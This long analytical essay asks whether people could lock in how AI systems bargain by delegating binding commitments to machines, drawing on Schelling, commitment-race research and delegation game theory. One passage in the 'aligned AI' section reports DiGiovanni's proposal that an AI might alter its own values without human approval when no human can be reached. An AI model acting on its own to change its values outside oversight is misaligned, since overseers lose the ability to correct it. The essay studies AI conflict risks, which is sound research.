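# Could People Lock In AI Bargaining Early by Delegating Binding Commitments to Machines?

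## What it means to give a machine the power to commit

Chicken is a standard model of conflict in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Two drivers speed toward each other, and each would most like to keep straight while the other swerves. A driver who swerves alone loses face, and if neither swerves, both die. A common set of payoffs is 1 for the winner, −1 for a driver who swerves alone, 0 for each if both swerve and −1,000 for each in a crash. With these payoffs, a driver should swerve unless the chance of the other keeping straight is below one in a thousand.

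So a driver gains by looking like someone who will not swerve. The Globe and Mail's *Who's the chicken in Trump's high-stakes game?* quotes a method that the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described in 1965. The driver gets into the car visibly drunk, wears very dark glasses and throws the steering wheel out of the window once the car is at speed. Kahn added that the other driver has to be watching and must not be throwing out a wheel at the same time.

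The driver could instead keep the wheel, hand control to an autopilot built to hold the car straight, and climb into the back seat. If the driver has no way to take back control, the oncoming driver faces the same choice as before. But unlike a car with no wheel, the autopilot can follow a rule with exceptions, such as keeping straight unless the other car is an ambulance or also has an autopilot. The commitment is also harder to verify, because anyone can see that a wheel is gone, but nobody can see from the outside what a program will do or whether the passenger has kept a brake pedal.

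A *principal* is the person, firm or state on whose behalf a machine acts, and the machine is the *delegate*. The principal may keep an *override*, which is the ability to stop or change what the delegate does.

### Bargaining, commitment and credibility

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) counted taking the right of way from a taxi as bargaining, along with wage talks, tariffs, out-of-court settlements and the threat of massive retaliation. In all of these, more for one side means less for the other. The sides may never exchange a word; each watches the other and guesses what it will accept. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, applies this broad sense to AI systems and includes any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, from algorithmic trading and lawsuits to norms for settling space.

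Schelling asked why such disputes ever end. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. Many prices would suit both of them better than no sale, so a party who holds out for one of them could always give way a little, and the other party knows that too. A *commitment*, a restriction made in advance on one's own later choices, breaks the deadlock. If the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, any higher price costs him over $21,000 in all. That is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either take $16,000 or lose the sale.

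The bet works only if the seller knows about it and believes it. A commitment is *credible* when the other side has good reason to expect its maker to keep it, and *commitment power* is the ability to make credible commitments. Credibility matters most for threats, because carrying one out usually hurts both sides. A union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents has no reason to strike once the threat has failed, so it must bind itself beforehand.

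Schelling also saw that the seller could find the third party and pay them a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. A commitment that depends on another person is only as firm as that person's reluctance to sell a release. If a program collects the forfeit automatically instead, the seller has nobody to pay off, unless someone has kept the password to the program.

Schelling had already described delegation as a way to commit. A buyer can send an agent authorised to pay up to $16,000 by a board of directors that cannot meet again for months. A principal can also use an agent with different incentives. An insurance company, for example, can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private motorist because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. Schelling mentions machines in a footnote, which gives the examples of a time lock on a bank vault, which makes it pointless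 to threaten a clerk who cannot open it, and trucks with signs warning that the driver does not control the alarm and locks.

An AI delegate has far more discretion than a time lock. According to *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that negotiate for users, a user who delegates a refund dispute or the sale of a bicycle also hands over authority to bind the user, private information and a stake in the outcome. A human agent in that position owes the principal legal duties, including loyalty and staying within the authority given. An AI agent creates what *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls a specification-execution gap. The principal may have committed to fair dealing, but whether the commitment holds depends on how the agent behaves during the deal.

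The other side therefore has to be convinced that the principal cannot change the instructions and that the delegate will follow them. Publishing the delegate's code only partly solves this problem. *Conditional Recall* (2025), which reviews such devices, notes that the other side may be unable to inspect the code fully and that someone may modify it after the inspection.

A commitment made through a machine can still work if the machine's restriction occasionally fails. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, modelled people who meet in pairs and play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players do well by cooperating but each does better by cheating a partner who cooperates. Before playing, each person picks either an AI that can only cooperate or one that can also cheat, and each sees the other's pick. Some people would cooperate if they expected the same in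 return, but they cannot recognise one another. The visible restriction makes a user's cooperation believable without anyone having to judge the user's character. When Ao and Wu let the restriction occasionally fail, a small chance of failure could make the restricted AI more attractive, because its user kept other people's trust and sometimes regained the option to cheat. This holds only while failures are rare enough that others keep cooperating.

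Poor visibility does more damage in the same model, where a commitment gets weaker the less often others can see which AI a person has chosen. Visibility is also a problem in practice. The Agent2Agent Protocol, an emerging standard for communication between AI agents, requires each agent to publish a card with its identity, provider, version and capabilities. But Ao and Wu point out that the card does not yet certify any limits on what the agent will do.

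### Automation, commitment and lock-in

Automating a decision does not stop people from changing it. A thermostat automatically turns on the heating at 18 degrees, but this commits nobody, since the owner can turn the dial at any time. A landlord who seals the thermostat and shows the tenants the seal has made a commitment, because the tenants know the landlord has given up access to the dial. The thermostat itself works as it did before.

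Commitments also expire. A shop might set its software to ignore rivals' discounts for one week, with no way to change the rule before Sunday night. If the rivals can verify this, the commitment is real, but the shop is free again on Monday. Commitments in laboratory experiments on delegation are similarly short, lasting only until the game ends. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes people who act more fairly in bargaining games when they play through a programmed agent, and suggests that delegation works as a commitment because it stops players from changing course or reacting in anger during the game.

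*Lock-in* occurs when a policy persists because reversing it has become impossible or very difficult. It can happen without a commitment, as it did with the QWERTY keyboard, and it is not always bad. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to share some future resources before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, while neither knows which of them might dominate. The agreement would be worth little if the eventual winner could easily undo it. Enforcement in the scenario relies partly on commitments that AI makes possible.

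People fear locking in a bad *bargaining policy*, a rule for what to demand, what to accept and what to do if talks fail. In DiGiovanni's example, two AI systems contest a resource, one fixed on getting 50% of it and the other on 70%. These are *incompatible demands* because they add up to more than the whole resource. Each system then falls back on its policy for failed talks, which may be to leave the resource alone or to fight.

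Kahn's second condition was meant to exclude this case, in which both drivers throw out their steering wheels at the same time. It can happen without malice or much stupidity. Schelling imagined parties who bargain by letter. An offer binds its writer once it is signed, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives, so both can sign before either letter is delivered.

### Where the power to commit comes from

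Much of the writing on AI and commitment concerns power that AI systems would take or develop for themselves. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that an advanced AI could make devastating commitments far more easily than a person could, since it could "just alter the code". He also warned of commitment races, in which each side hurries to bind itself before the other does. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, similarly considers commitments made by the AIs themselves. *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda* covers changes to bargaining that leave every party better off whatever their original strategies were, and describes how AIs might deploy subagents bound to auditable instructions.

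The power to make binding commitments may arrive late. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Anni Leskelä surveyed ways AI systems might bind themselves and found serious drawbacks in all of them. Systems trained with present methods may be as opaque to one another as human brains are. Leskelä described a possible future in which early AI systems are poor at committing despite superhuman ability elsewhere, and only successors deliberately rebuilt to be transparent can make strong commitments.

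People could supply commitment power much sooner, because they can put it outside the AI. The autopilot in the back-seat driver's car doesn't need to understand Chicken. For agents that send documents, make payments and book services, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes enforcement that prevents a breach whether or not the agent is willing to comply, on the grounds that training can make compliance more likely but cannot guarantee it. The restricted AI in Ao and Wu's model is another example, since the restriction comes with the product and the user only has to choose it. A mediocre model with restrictions that nobody can remove is therefore more firmly committed than a brilliant one whose operator can retrain it overnight.

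Leskelä warns, however, that a clever party who installs a simple device may also have arranged a way around it, and that automatic mechanisms cope badly with unforeseen events. Leskelä also expects that AI systems will generally find it easier to commit to cooperation than to extortion, because the target of a threat has little reason to go through a demanding process to verify it. The exception is crude machinery, which works well for destructive threats but may be unable to represent a complicated trade. If that is right, the commitments people could most easily delegate to early AI systems include destructive threats, which they should least want to delegate.

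DiGiovanni's model covers little of this. It leaves out the strategic choices of the AIs' human developers, which DiGiovanni acknowledges is a simplification.

### The question and the evidence for it

Those human choices matter most if AI develops gradually. *Takeoff* is the rise from human-level to far superhuman AI, which could take years (a *slow takeoff*) or days to months (a *fast takeoff*). A slow takeoff is less reassuring about bargaining if people give early AI systems the means to bind themselves. Otherwise, those systems may lack the means, and people would have time to notice a bad policy and change it.

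The question is whether people could delegate binding commitments to machines and so fix how AI systems bargain before those systems could bind themselves. If so, a slow takeoff would not by itself rule out early lock-in.

In the feared case, powerful AI systems bargain over something of enormous value with demands that people fixed for them years before, and neither the systems nor the people can back down. Nobody has observed this, so evidence has to come from cases where people have already given machines part of the power to commit, whether to carry out a threat, hold to a price, execute a deal or negotiate.

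Automated retaliation comes closest in its stakes. Leskelä cites nuclear controls that the Soviet Union presumably built so that sensor input alone could trigger them, and finds it odd that it told outsiders so little about them. But a retaliation system has one response and does not negotiate, and there are very few cases to learn from. Pricing algorithms, the programs that firms use to set prices, are common, and they react to rivals repeatedly, which is bargaining in Schelling's tacit sense. But a firm can usually replace its pricing software, and a price war puts money at risk rather than lives.

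Smart contracts are programs that carry out the terms of a deal when set conditions occur. They run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Some give no party a way to override them, so they resemble the discarded steering wheel more closely than pricing software does. Smart contracts can directly control only what the ledger records, and they mostly execute agreements that both sides chose to enter.

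AI agents that negotiate for people are the closest technological match, because they work out demands and concessions in ordinary language, as more powerful systems might. But they mostly lack the power to bind the people they represent. They tend to negotiate over modest sums in short sessions, and a person who dislikes the result can usually give the next negotiation to someone else.

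## The argument that people could cause early lock-in

Suppose two states dispute an undersea gas field. Each gives a program control of the valves at its end of a shared pipeline, with instructions to accept no less than 60% of the field and to close the valves if the other state refuses. Each parliament then passes a law requiring a two-thirds majority to change the program. The field is small, and both states could afford the losses from a closed pipeline. But the programs do well in other disputes, so officials assign them more negotiations, and engineers keep upgrading their AI models without changing the 60% rule. Thirty years later the two systems are negotiating over mineral rights to the Moon, and each still demands at least 60%, so no division can satisfy both.

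Neither state built an AI that could bind itself. The binding came from a law and some valves. In general form, the argument has five premises:

1. Principals gain an advantage in bargaining by delegating firm demands to machines.
2. Machines hold to those demands better than people would.
3. The other parties can see that the machines will hold to them.
4. Several parties delegate in this way, and their demands are incompatible.
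5. Some of these bargaining policies survive until the stakes are very large.

If all five are true, people can fix how powerful AI systems bargain well before those systems could fix it for themselves.

None of the premises requires an AI that can commit itself. Whether principals gain from making firm demands depends on how the other side reacts. A simple timer can stick to a rule better than a person can, and outsiders can inspect it. The demands conflict because people chose them without knowing what others had chosen, and they persist because people find them hard or unprofitable to change. Powerful AI enters the argument only at the last step, when it inherits the policy.

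### Why principals would hurry to commit

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo's explanation of why agents would hurry to make commitments starts with agents that choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls them cowards because they give in to a credible threat whenever resisting would be worse, and bullies because they make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in.

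Concern for reputation usually keeps agents from giving in to threats. Even a purely calculating child refuses to hand over lunch money if doing so would invite more bullying later. Kokotajlo worries about cases where the stakes are so high, or reputation matters so little, that agents give in anyway. In those cases, whoever commits first gets more, because an agent that learns of a commitment before making its own has to treat it as fixed.

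That gives each agent a reason to commit while it is still ignorant. All of them would do better if they first studied the situation and one another, but an agent that keeps studying may discover a rival's commitment and have to adapt to it. So agents commit sooner than they should, and with less thought. In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard formulas for a fair division. Nash's maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. The formulas can give different answers, and when the AGIs meet many years later they end up in all-out war, although neither set out to take more than a fair share.

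Kokotajlo labelled these claims as weakly held and was not certain the problem was big, but by September 2020 ranked it among the most important things to think about.

Human principals only partly resemble these agents. Threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society. Kokotajlo raises this objection and answers it mostly by pointing to features of AGI, such as being harder to retaliate against. That answer mostly doesn't apply to a supermarket chain or a ministry, which has to worry about courts and neighbours. But Kokotajlo also notes that people do make brutal threats, especially under anarchy. The incentive to bind a machine should therefore be strongest between states, and perhaps among anonymous traders online.

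*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a milder version of the same pressure. It says that many companies will probably offer many different assistants, which could lead to an arms race in the commitments that assistants can make and carry out. An assistant that commits more credibly is more likely to get its user a good result, possibly while leaving other people worse off.

A short passage in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, comes closest to stating the first four premises. It warns that a threat may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives a principal a reason to delegate the threat to an AI, and that the situation gets worse if rivals make incompatible commitments. The passage gives no data on how often principals behave this way, and AI agents able to make commitments were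 not yet widespread when the survey was published.

### What could hold a machine to its demand

Leskelä's *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys the ways AI systems might commit to one another. Leskelä wanted mechanisms that could express many kinds of commitment, work with many AI designs and use fewer resources than the deals they made possible were worth. None of the candidates clearly met all three criteria.

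Some methods of commitment would need very advanced AI. Systems might read one another's code, or jointly build an arbitrator far more powerful than any of them to check their intentions. People could help set up such an arbitrator, but Leskelä doubts that it would be easy. Researchers have mapped the 302 neurons of a tiny worm, yet after years of work they still don't understand most of how its nervous system works, so the arbitrator might need to be enormously more capable than the systems it judged.

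Other commitment mechanisms are older than AI, and people can use them now. A company can sink money into a factory that is useless for anything else. An army can mobilise troops at such expense that recalling them makes no sense. Automatic devices can also make a commitment credible, because outsiders need to understand only the device, not the person who installed it. But somebody has to choose the trigger well in advance, and Leskelä notes that unusual weather has brought nuclear warning systems close to a mistaken launch.

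Economists call Schelling's trick of appointing an agent with different incentives *strategic delegation*. If the owners of a firm tell its manager to keep the firm in the market whatever happens to profits, the manager will fight a new competitor that the owners would have tolerated. Leskelä objects that the other side must still verify what the agent wants, and that this is no easier with an AI agent as complicated as its principal. One remedy would be to train the agent for a single negotiation and let the other side watch the training. But somebody has to enforce the result afterwards, which probably takes a more general agent whose goals are again hard to verify.

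Reputation built at low stakes is weak evidence of what an agent will do at high stakes. If stakes grow over time, almost any agent prefers to keep its word while they are low, whatever it plans to do later. A program's record of sticking to its price through a thousand small sales is therefore little evidence of what its owner will allow when the whole company is at risk. This weakens premise 3 in the high-stakes cases where premise 5 relies on it, unless the owner has actually lost the ability to interfere.

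Leskelä's survey covers AIs that commit to other AIs, so it supports the argument about people only indirectly. It does suggest what an early delegated commitment would look like. Simple devices are crude, but a principal could work around this by having a capable model negotiate while a separate device, which can't sign anything below 60%, does the signing. The other side would have to inspect only the device and confirm that the principal had no other way to sign.

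### Demands that collide

In 2022, Clifton asked in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* why intelligent agents would ever fight when another outcome would be better for all of them. The essay, part of a sequence on conflict between AGIs by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, traces such conflicts to three main causes.

The agents may have private information, so that one attacks believing the other will back down. They may be unable to commit to peace. For instance, if one country is about to become much stronger, its rival may attack now because the growing country cannot credibly promise to stay weak or pay compensation. The agents may also miscoordinate. Clifton's central example of this is incompatible commitments, where each agent commits to accepting only certain settlements and to punishing anyone who refuses them, while still uncertain what the others will commit to.

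Better commitment devices help parties keep promises of peace that they would otherwise break. They don't by themselves stop parties from committing to incompatible demands, and Clifton warns that they could make this more likely. A small improvement in these devices may do harm where a large one would help, because parties who can make slightly more credible threats may make more of them and then have to carry some out.

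Premises 3 and 4 are in some tension. A principal gains from a commitment only if the other side can see it, but a party who sees it in time has a good reason not to make an incompatible one. Collisions therefore require a delay before each side sees the other's commitment, as with Schelling's letters. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes the same problem for two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either has verified what the other has done.

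Each side could try to avoid deadlock with an escape clause, a promise to lower its demand if it verified that the other had made an incompatible one. DiGiovanni argues that an AI might refuse the clause, because a rival who knew about it could make a high demand and wait for the clause to take effect. A finance minister could refuse for the same reason.

Clifton and DiGiovanni have both noted that people could cause such collisions too. Clifton wanted early teams of people and AIs to start with assumptions about bargaining that were good enough to keep them from locking in catastrophic commitments. In the comments on the 2023 post *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni said one reason to work on the problem now was that the human predecessors of early AGIs might make bad decisions about commitment races and lock those decisions into the AGIs.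 In the April 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni again listed humans alongside AIs among those who might hastily make crude commitments.

These remarks are only a sentence or two long. DiGiovanni's June 2026 model, in which AIs choose their own commitments before they bargain, leaves out their developers' choices. Such a model could include a 60% rule that a parliament passed decades earlier only as a fixed starting condition. The model also covers two agents at a time, which removes reputation, one of the forces most likely to restrain a human principal. It therefore doesn't explain how the starting commitments came about or whether people could have made them.

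### Why a slow takeoff cuts both ways

A takeoff that lasted fifteen years would leave time to pass a law about valves, while one that lasted two weeks would not. In fifteen years, companies could sell negotiating systems, customers could come to depend on them, and rivals could copy the systems that got good terms. A slow takeoff also makes it more likely that several parties stay roughly equal, which premise 4 requires, because a party has little reason to bargain hard with a rival that is far behind.

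The order in which AI systems gain abilities also matters. Clifton notes that early in a slow takeoff, they may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can design successors, examine an opponent's inner workings or reflect on their own reasoning well enough to foresee trouble. Such systems might not be much better than people at solving problems of trust. More transparent successors might do better, but building them takes time, and a developer who stops to do so may fall behind. If people have already given the early systems firm demands, those systems will be bound by commitments during this dangerous period without the skills to undo them.

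More time also means more chances to correct mistakes. In the gas example, the pipeline closes, heating bills go up and voters complain. If each country held an election every four years, it would hold about seven before the systems reached the Moon. Customers replace software more often than voters replace governments. In a two-week takeoff, by contrast, people would add very few new commitments but would have no chance to repeal the old ones.

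However, people may not learn from experience that a bargaining policy is flawed. A policy of demanding 60% works well against everyone who gives way, so its owner has no reason to change it. Someone on another continent may have an identical policy and no reason to change it either, and the flaw appears only when the two bargain with each other. Kokotajlo's warring AGIs had the same problem, since their ideas of fairness caused no trouble for years. A slow takeoff therefore helps if people with incompatible policies bargain with each other early, over small sums, and somebody then changes the policies. It helps much less if they spend those years bargaining with weaker opponents who give way.

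So early lock-in depends on whether people add hard-to-reverse commitments faster than they find and remove the bad ones, and we can't infer much about that from the length of the takeoff alone.

### Could wiser successors deal with it?

One reader of DiGiovanni's 2023 post asked why these problems couldn't be left to the AIs. They are largely technical problems in bargaining and decision theory, which future systems should be good at, and those systems will also have information about the strategic situation that people can now only guess at. The objection has become stronger as AI has improved at hard technical work.

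DiGiovanni agreed that some questions can safely wait, but argued that an AI could become powerful enough to bargain over something enormous without being brilliant at bargaining. Commitment races also differ from most problems that an AI would have practised on. Skill at problems that don't involve another agent may not carry over, because the best choice in a commitment race depends on what the other agent does, and capable AIs with different experience may expect different opponents.

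One popular proposal is to accept unfair demands just rarely enough that making them doesn't pay. Suppose two agents are dividing $10, and $5 each is fair. If one accepts a demand for $6 slightly less than five times in six, an opponent who demands $6 will average just under $5. But as DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, this deters only an opponent who chooses a demand in response to the policy. If the opponent has already fixed its demand at $6 without looking, on the theory that most agents yield to demands that can't be changed, both will get nothing about one time in six. That would be a terrible rate if failing to agree meant war. DiGiovanni gives training AIs to follow this kind of policy, with no other safeguards, as an example of a human decision that is probably bad. Well-meaning developers could easily make this mistake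 because the policy sounds so reasonable.

In the same post, DiGiovanni predicts that smart agents will likely avoid catastrophic conflict overall. The 2026 agenda predicts that AIs will likely find and use safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to bargaining that leave everybody better off. The concern is that people or early AIs may rule out these improvements first. As of April 2026, DiGiovanni had found models mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about them, even with plenty of context, but expected the range of tasks they were useful for to grow quickly. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports a first round of tests of whether models will make commitments that unwisely rule out the improvements, and says very limited capacity is holding back the whole effort.

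Some good deals, such as the one between the United States and China in Forethought's scenario, depend on being made early. Delaying all lasting agreements until everyone knows more and has reflected longer, as many people recommend, would therefore also have a downside, because those deals would be lost.

The deferral objection is a good reply to the idea that people must solve the theory of bargaining now, but it fails against premise 5 because it assumes that the successors will be free to act on what they learn. They can edit an ordinary program, but if they inherit a signing device that nobody can open, they can foresee a collision without being able to prevent it.

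A successor might not want to edit the program even if it could. Suppose two wise systems each inherit a demand for 60%. Both can see that a deal would be better than a fight, but each would prefer the other to drop to 40%, and a reputation for being unable to move is useful in that negotiation. A system that still serves the original principal may therefore see the old commitment as an asset.

People who have not yet delegated anything could most easily leave the question to successors. But they would have to give up whatever advantage premise 1 offers while their rivals might not, which would create the same race Kokotajlo describes, this time between people.

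### Would an aligned AI ask first?

An *intent-aligned* AI tries to do what its overseers want. Before starting a war or permanently closing a pipeline, it should check that it has understood them. This is a serious objection to stories in which a loyal AI starts a disaster through a misunderstanding. In most of those stories, checking would prevent the disaster if the AI could reach its overseers and had time to wait for an answer.

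Here, however, the principal has already taken the irreversible step. The two parliaments deliberately made the 60% rule hard to change, because a program that checks with the ministry before closing the valves is a much weaker threat. A principal who wants the bargaining advantage therefore has a reason to forbid consultation or make it useless. Even if a loyal AI did ask, the minister might regret the rule but lack the votes to change it. Loyalty can even strengthen premise 2, since a loyal AI may reliably carry out bad instructions too.

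The humans overseeing an AI may also be unreachable when it needs their approval. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve a change that could make later threats less harmful. DiGiovanni suggests letting the AI make only that change without approval when it cannot contact any human.

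Speed causes a more ordinary version of the problem. On May 6, 2010, the US stock market lost roughly $1 trillion in 15 minutes, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. Fast trading algorithms contributed, although later studies concluded they did not cause the crash. Competition pushes traders towards programs that act much faster than their supervisors can. But the response included a temporary halt in trading, a crude override that doesn't require anyone to understand what the programs are doing.

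Even people with the time and authority to intervene can make the wrong decision. During the Iraq war in 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Its operators had one minute to override the system and decided to trust it. This is a single case in which people had very little time to think, but it shows that people can have an override and still fail to use it well.

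Clifton proposes a manual for overseers on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage in an AI. DiGiovanni thinks AIs should at least be told to be cautious about making such decisions without consulting people, provided the people know enough to answer. Both proposals would reduce the AI's mistakes, but they protect against the principal's own mistakes only if the principal has kept the power to override the AI. Some principals may choose to keep it. Several governments and legislators have tried to keep AI out of the nuclear chain of command, which means accepting that their threats will be less automatic in exchange for control. The incentive in premise 1 is therefore real, but other considerations can outweigh it, and how often they do is an empirical question.

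### Which premises are empirical

Game theory can settle part of premise 1. Given assumptions about what each side knows and how it responds, it can show whether a principal gains from a firm demand and whether delegation adds anything. But it can't show whether actual governments and firms notice that gain or value it enough to give up control.

Premises 2 and 3 are empirical. People may secretly keep an override, programs may not follow their instructions, and the other side may not believe what it is told. Smart contracts are the best test of whether outsiders can verify a machine's commitment. AI negotiators can show whether a model sticks to a demand when someone argues with it, and automated retaliation shows whether states will give up control over something very important to them.

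The arithmetic in premise 4, 60 plus 60, is simple, but it is harder to estimate how often such collisions would happen. Pricing algorithms can give some idea. They might end up in conflict, or they might settle on terms that benefit the firms and hurt their customers.

Premise 5 has the least evidence. Contracts, laws and old software give only a rough idea of how long a bargaining policy might last. The argument also needs all five premises to be true. If each were 70% likely given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 17%. Those figures are only an illustration, and good evidence on a single premise could change the total a great deal. But a 17% chance of locking in something catastrophic would be enough to worry about.

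## What game theory says about committing through a delegate

Schelling's point about agents with fixed instructions applies to governments as well as to house buyers. American negotiators can hold to a position on tariffs when a law requires it and Congress clearly won't meet in time to change the law. If the negotiators were free to make the best deal available, foreign governments might expect them to concede rather than let the talks fail.

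A machine can follow such instructions more literally than a diplomat. Whether this helps its principal depends on what the other side does, as a small game shows.

### Dividing 100

Ana and Ben have to divide 100, and each sends a machine to bargain. A flexible delegate takes the best deal it can get. A fixed delegate demands 60 and cannot accept less. Two flexible delegates split the 100 equally. A flexible delegate that meets a fixed one settles for 40, because 40 is better than nothing. Two fixed delegates can't agree, so Ana and Ben both get nothing.

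| | Ben's delegate is flexible | Ben's delegate is fixed on 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's delegate is flexible | 50 each | Ana 40, Ben 60 |
| Ana's delegate is fixed on 60 | Ana 60, Ben 40 | 0 each |

Suppose they choose their delegates at the same time. If Ana is sure Ben's will be flexible, she should send a fixed one and get 60 instead of 50. If she is sure Ben's will be fixed, she should send a flexible one and get 40 instead of nothing. The two outcomes with exactly one fixed delegate are therefore *Nash equilibria*, meaning that neither person could do better by changing only their own choice. Each prefers the outcome where their own delegate is fixed.

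In a third equilibrium, Ana and Ben each choose at random, so neither can predict the other. If Ben fixes his delegate with probability *p*, a flexible delegate earns Ana 50(1 − *p*) + 40*p*, or 50 − 10*p*, on average, and a fixed one earns her 60(1 − *p*). She is willing to choose at random only if these are equal, which happens when *p* is 0.2. Ben faces the same payoffs, so each commits 20% of the time, and they clash 4% of the time. Each gets 48 on average, 2 less than if neither could commit.

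Now suppose a clash costs each of them 100, as a closed pipeline or a war might. A fixed delegate then earns 60(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, and the two choices are equally good when *p* is 1/15. Only one pair in 225 clashes, or about 0.4%, and the average payoff rises to 49.3. In general, if a clash costs each side *L*, each commits with probability 10/(50 + *L*). As *L* grows, the chance of a clash falls fast enough that the expected loss falls too. When a clash costs 10,000, only about one pair in a million clashes.

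For catastrophic clashes to be too rare to matter, the principals have to know the odds, and the room for error shrinks as the stakes rise. Suppose each side loses 100 in a clash, and Ana puts the chance that Ben commits at 5% instead of 1/15. She then expects 52 from a fixed delegate and 49.5 otherwise, so she commits. If Ben makes the same small mistake about her, he commits too and a clash is certain.

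The risk also accumulates with repetition. Even at the correct odds of one in 225, at least one clash is more likely than not within 156 independent negotiations.

### Seeing the other side's commitment

If Ana fixes her delegate first and Ben sees this before he chooses, he takes the 40 and they don't clash. Schelling reached the same conclusion about an imaginary society where everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. The first firm offer wins there, because the other person can only accept or reject it.

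A delay brings the clash back, as it did with Schelling's letters. If proof of Ana's choice reaches Ben after he has chosen, the effect is the same as if they had chosen at the same time.

Ben may not want the proof to arrive any sooner. Schelling pointed out that a party known to be unreachable can have an advantage, because no message can deter that party from committing. If Ana knows that Ben won't open his mail until he has committed his delegate, she is better off sending a flexible one. But Ana may have stopped opening her mail too, in which case neither can send a message that deters the other.

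Visibility matters again when the delegates meet. The flexible delegate in the table settles for 40 because it recognises a fixed one, but any delegate could claim to be fixed. If Ben's delegate stands firm, it gets 50 from a bluffer and nothing from a delegate that really is fixed, so it should give way only if it thinks the claim has more than a one in five chance of being true. If it would lose 100 in a clash, the threshold falls to one in 15. A poorly verified commitment can therefore work if a clash would be terrible. This makes premise 3 of the argument for early lock-in easier to satisfy when the stakes are high, but it also makes bluffing more attractive.

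Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the advantage of moving first disappears if the second mover observes the first move with even slight error. In the worked example, suppose Ben can have Ana's delegate inspected, but the inspector is sometimes wrong. Ben is convinced that Ana will send a flexible delegate, so he always fixes his own, and if the inspector reports that Ana's is fixed, he assumes the inspector is wrong. Ana gains nothing by committing if Ben ignores the evidence, so she sends a flexible delegate, as he expected. Ana could still get 60 in another equilibrium, but moving first no longer guarantees it.

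Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's finding depends on ignoring equilibria where players randomise. If errors in observing the first move are small, one of these equilibria always preserves almost all of the first mover's advantage. Experienced players in a laboratory test, *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, also did not behave as Bagwell predicted. Occasional mistakes in auditing a delegate are therefore unlikely to make commitment useless.

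The damage may be greater when the other side can't see clearly how much a party is claiming. In Wolitzky's *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (2022), one side claims a share of some resource, and the other gets only a rough signal of the claim before accepting it or starting a fight. Some fights happen even though the two sides know each other's preferences. If the responder always accepted, the claimant would take more than the responder could tolerate, so the responder has to refuse sometimes. Blurrier signals lead to more fighting. If refusal starts a permanent conflict, the two sides become almost certain to end up in one when the game goes on for long enough.

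Wolitzky also studied a version where the sides take turns making claims. Each side does better when the other can read its claims clearly and when it reads the other's poorly. A firm with skilled lawyers and a chief executive too busy to study counteroffers has both advantages. A principal who published a delegate's demand and gave the delegate no way to receive messages would have them too. This is worrying because two principals who both did so could not discover in time that their demands collided.

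### Secret instructions and instructions that can change

Schelling's agent needed instructions that were visible and hard to change. Economists have since studied what happens when one of these conditions fails.

If the instructions are secret, committing to them may achieve nothing. Ben reacts to what he expects Ana's instructions to be, and she can't change his expectations by changing a document he never sees. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that secret contracts lead to the same equilibrium outcomes as when the principals play for themselves. This holds if everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent, and if principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort.

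Katz thought these conditions would typically fail. Terms that a principal includes only to motivate an agent or share risk may then also commit the agent in dealings with others. For example, a salesman who earns a commission only on sales above $500 has a reason to refuse $450, because he would earn nothing on the sale. A program doesn't need incentive pay, so this accidental commitment may be weaker for machines. The contract between the principal and the company that runs the program could still create it.

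Delegation can achieve far more when contracts are public. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai showed in *Observable Contracts* (1991) that if everyone knows the contracts between principals and agents, any efficient outcome can become the only equilibrium of the delegation game. An outcome is efficient if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. When people divide 100, every division that leaves nothing over is efficient, including 50–50 and 99–1. Public delegation can therefore prevent clashes, but Ana and Ben can't use this result to predict which division they will get.

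A public contract can still fail if the people who signed it can rewrite it. *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) illustrates this with a game in which a proposer makes either a generous offer, worth 3 to the responder, or a stingy one, worth 1. A responder who would accept either will get the stingy offer. The responder can avoid this by signing a contract with a third party under which accepting the stingy offer leaves the responder worse off than rejecting it.

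If the contract is public and permanent, the proposer has to be generous. If it is permanent but secret, either a generous or a stingy offer is possible in equilibrium. If the signatories can rewrite the contract after seeing the offer, it has no effect, even when it is public. The proposer knows that after a stingy offer, both signatories gain by cancelling the penalty and sharing the benefit.

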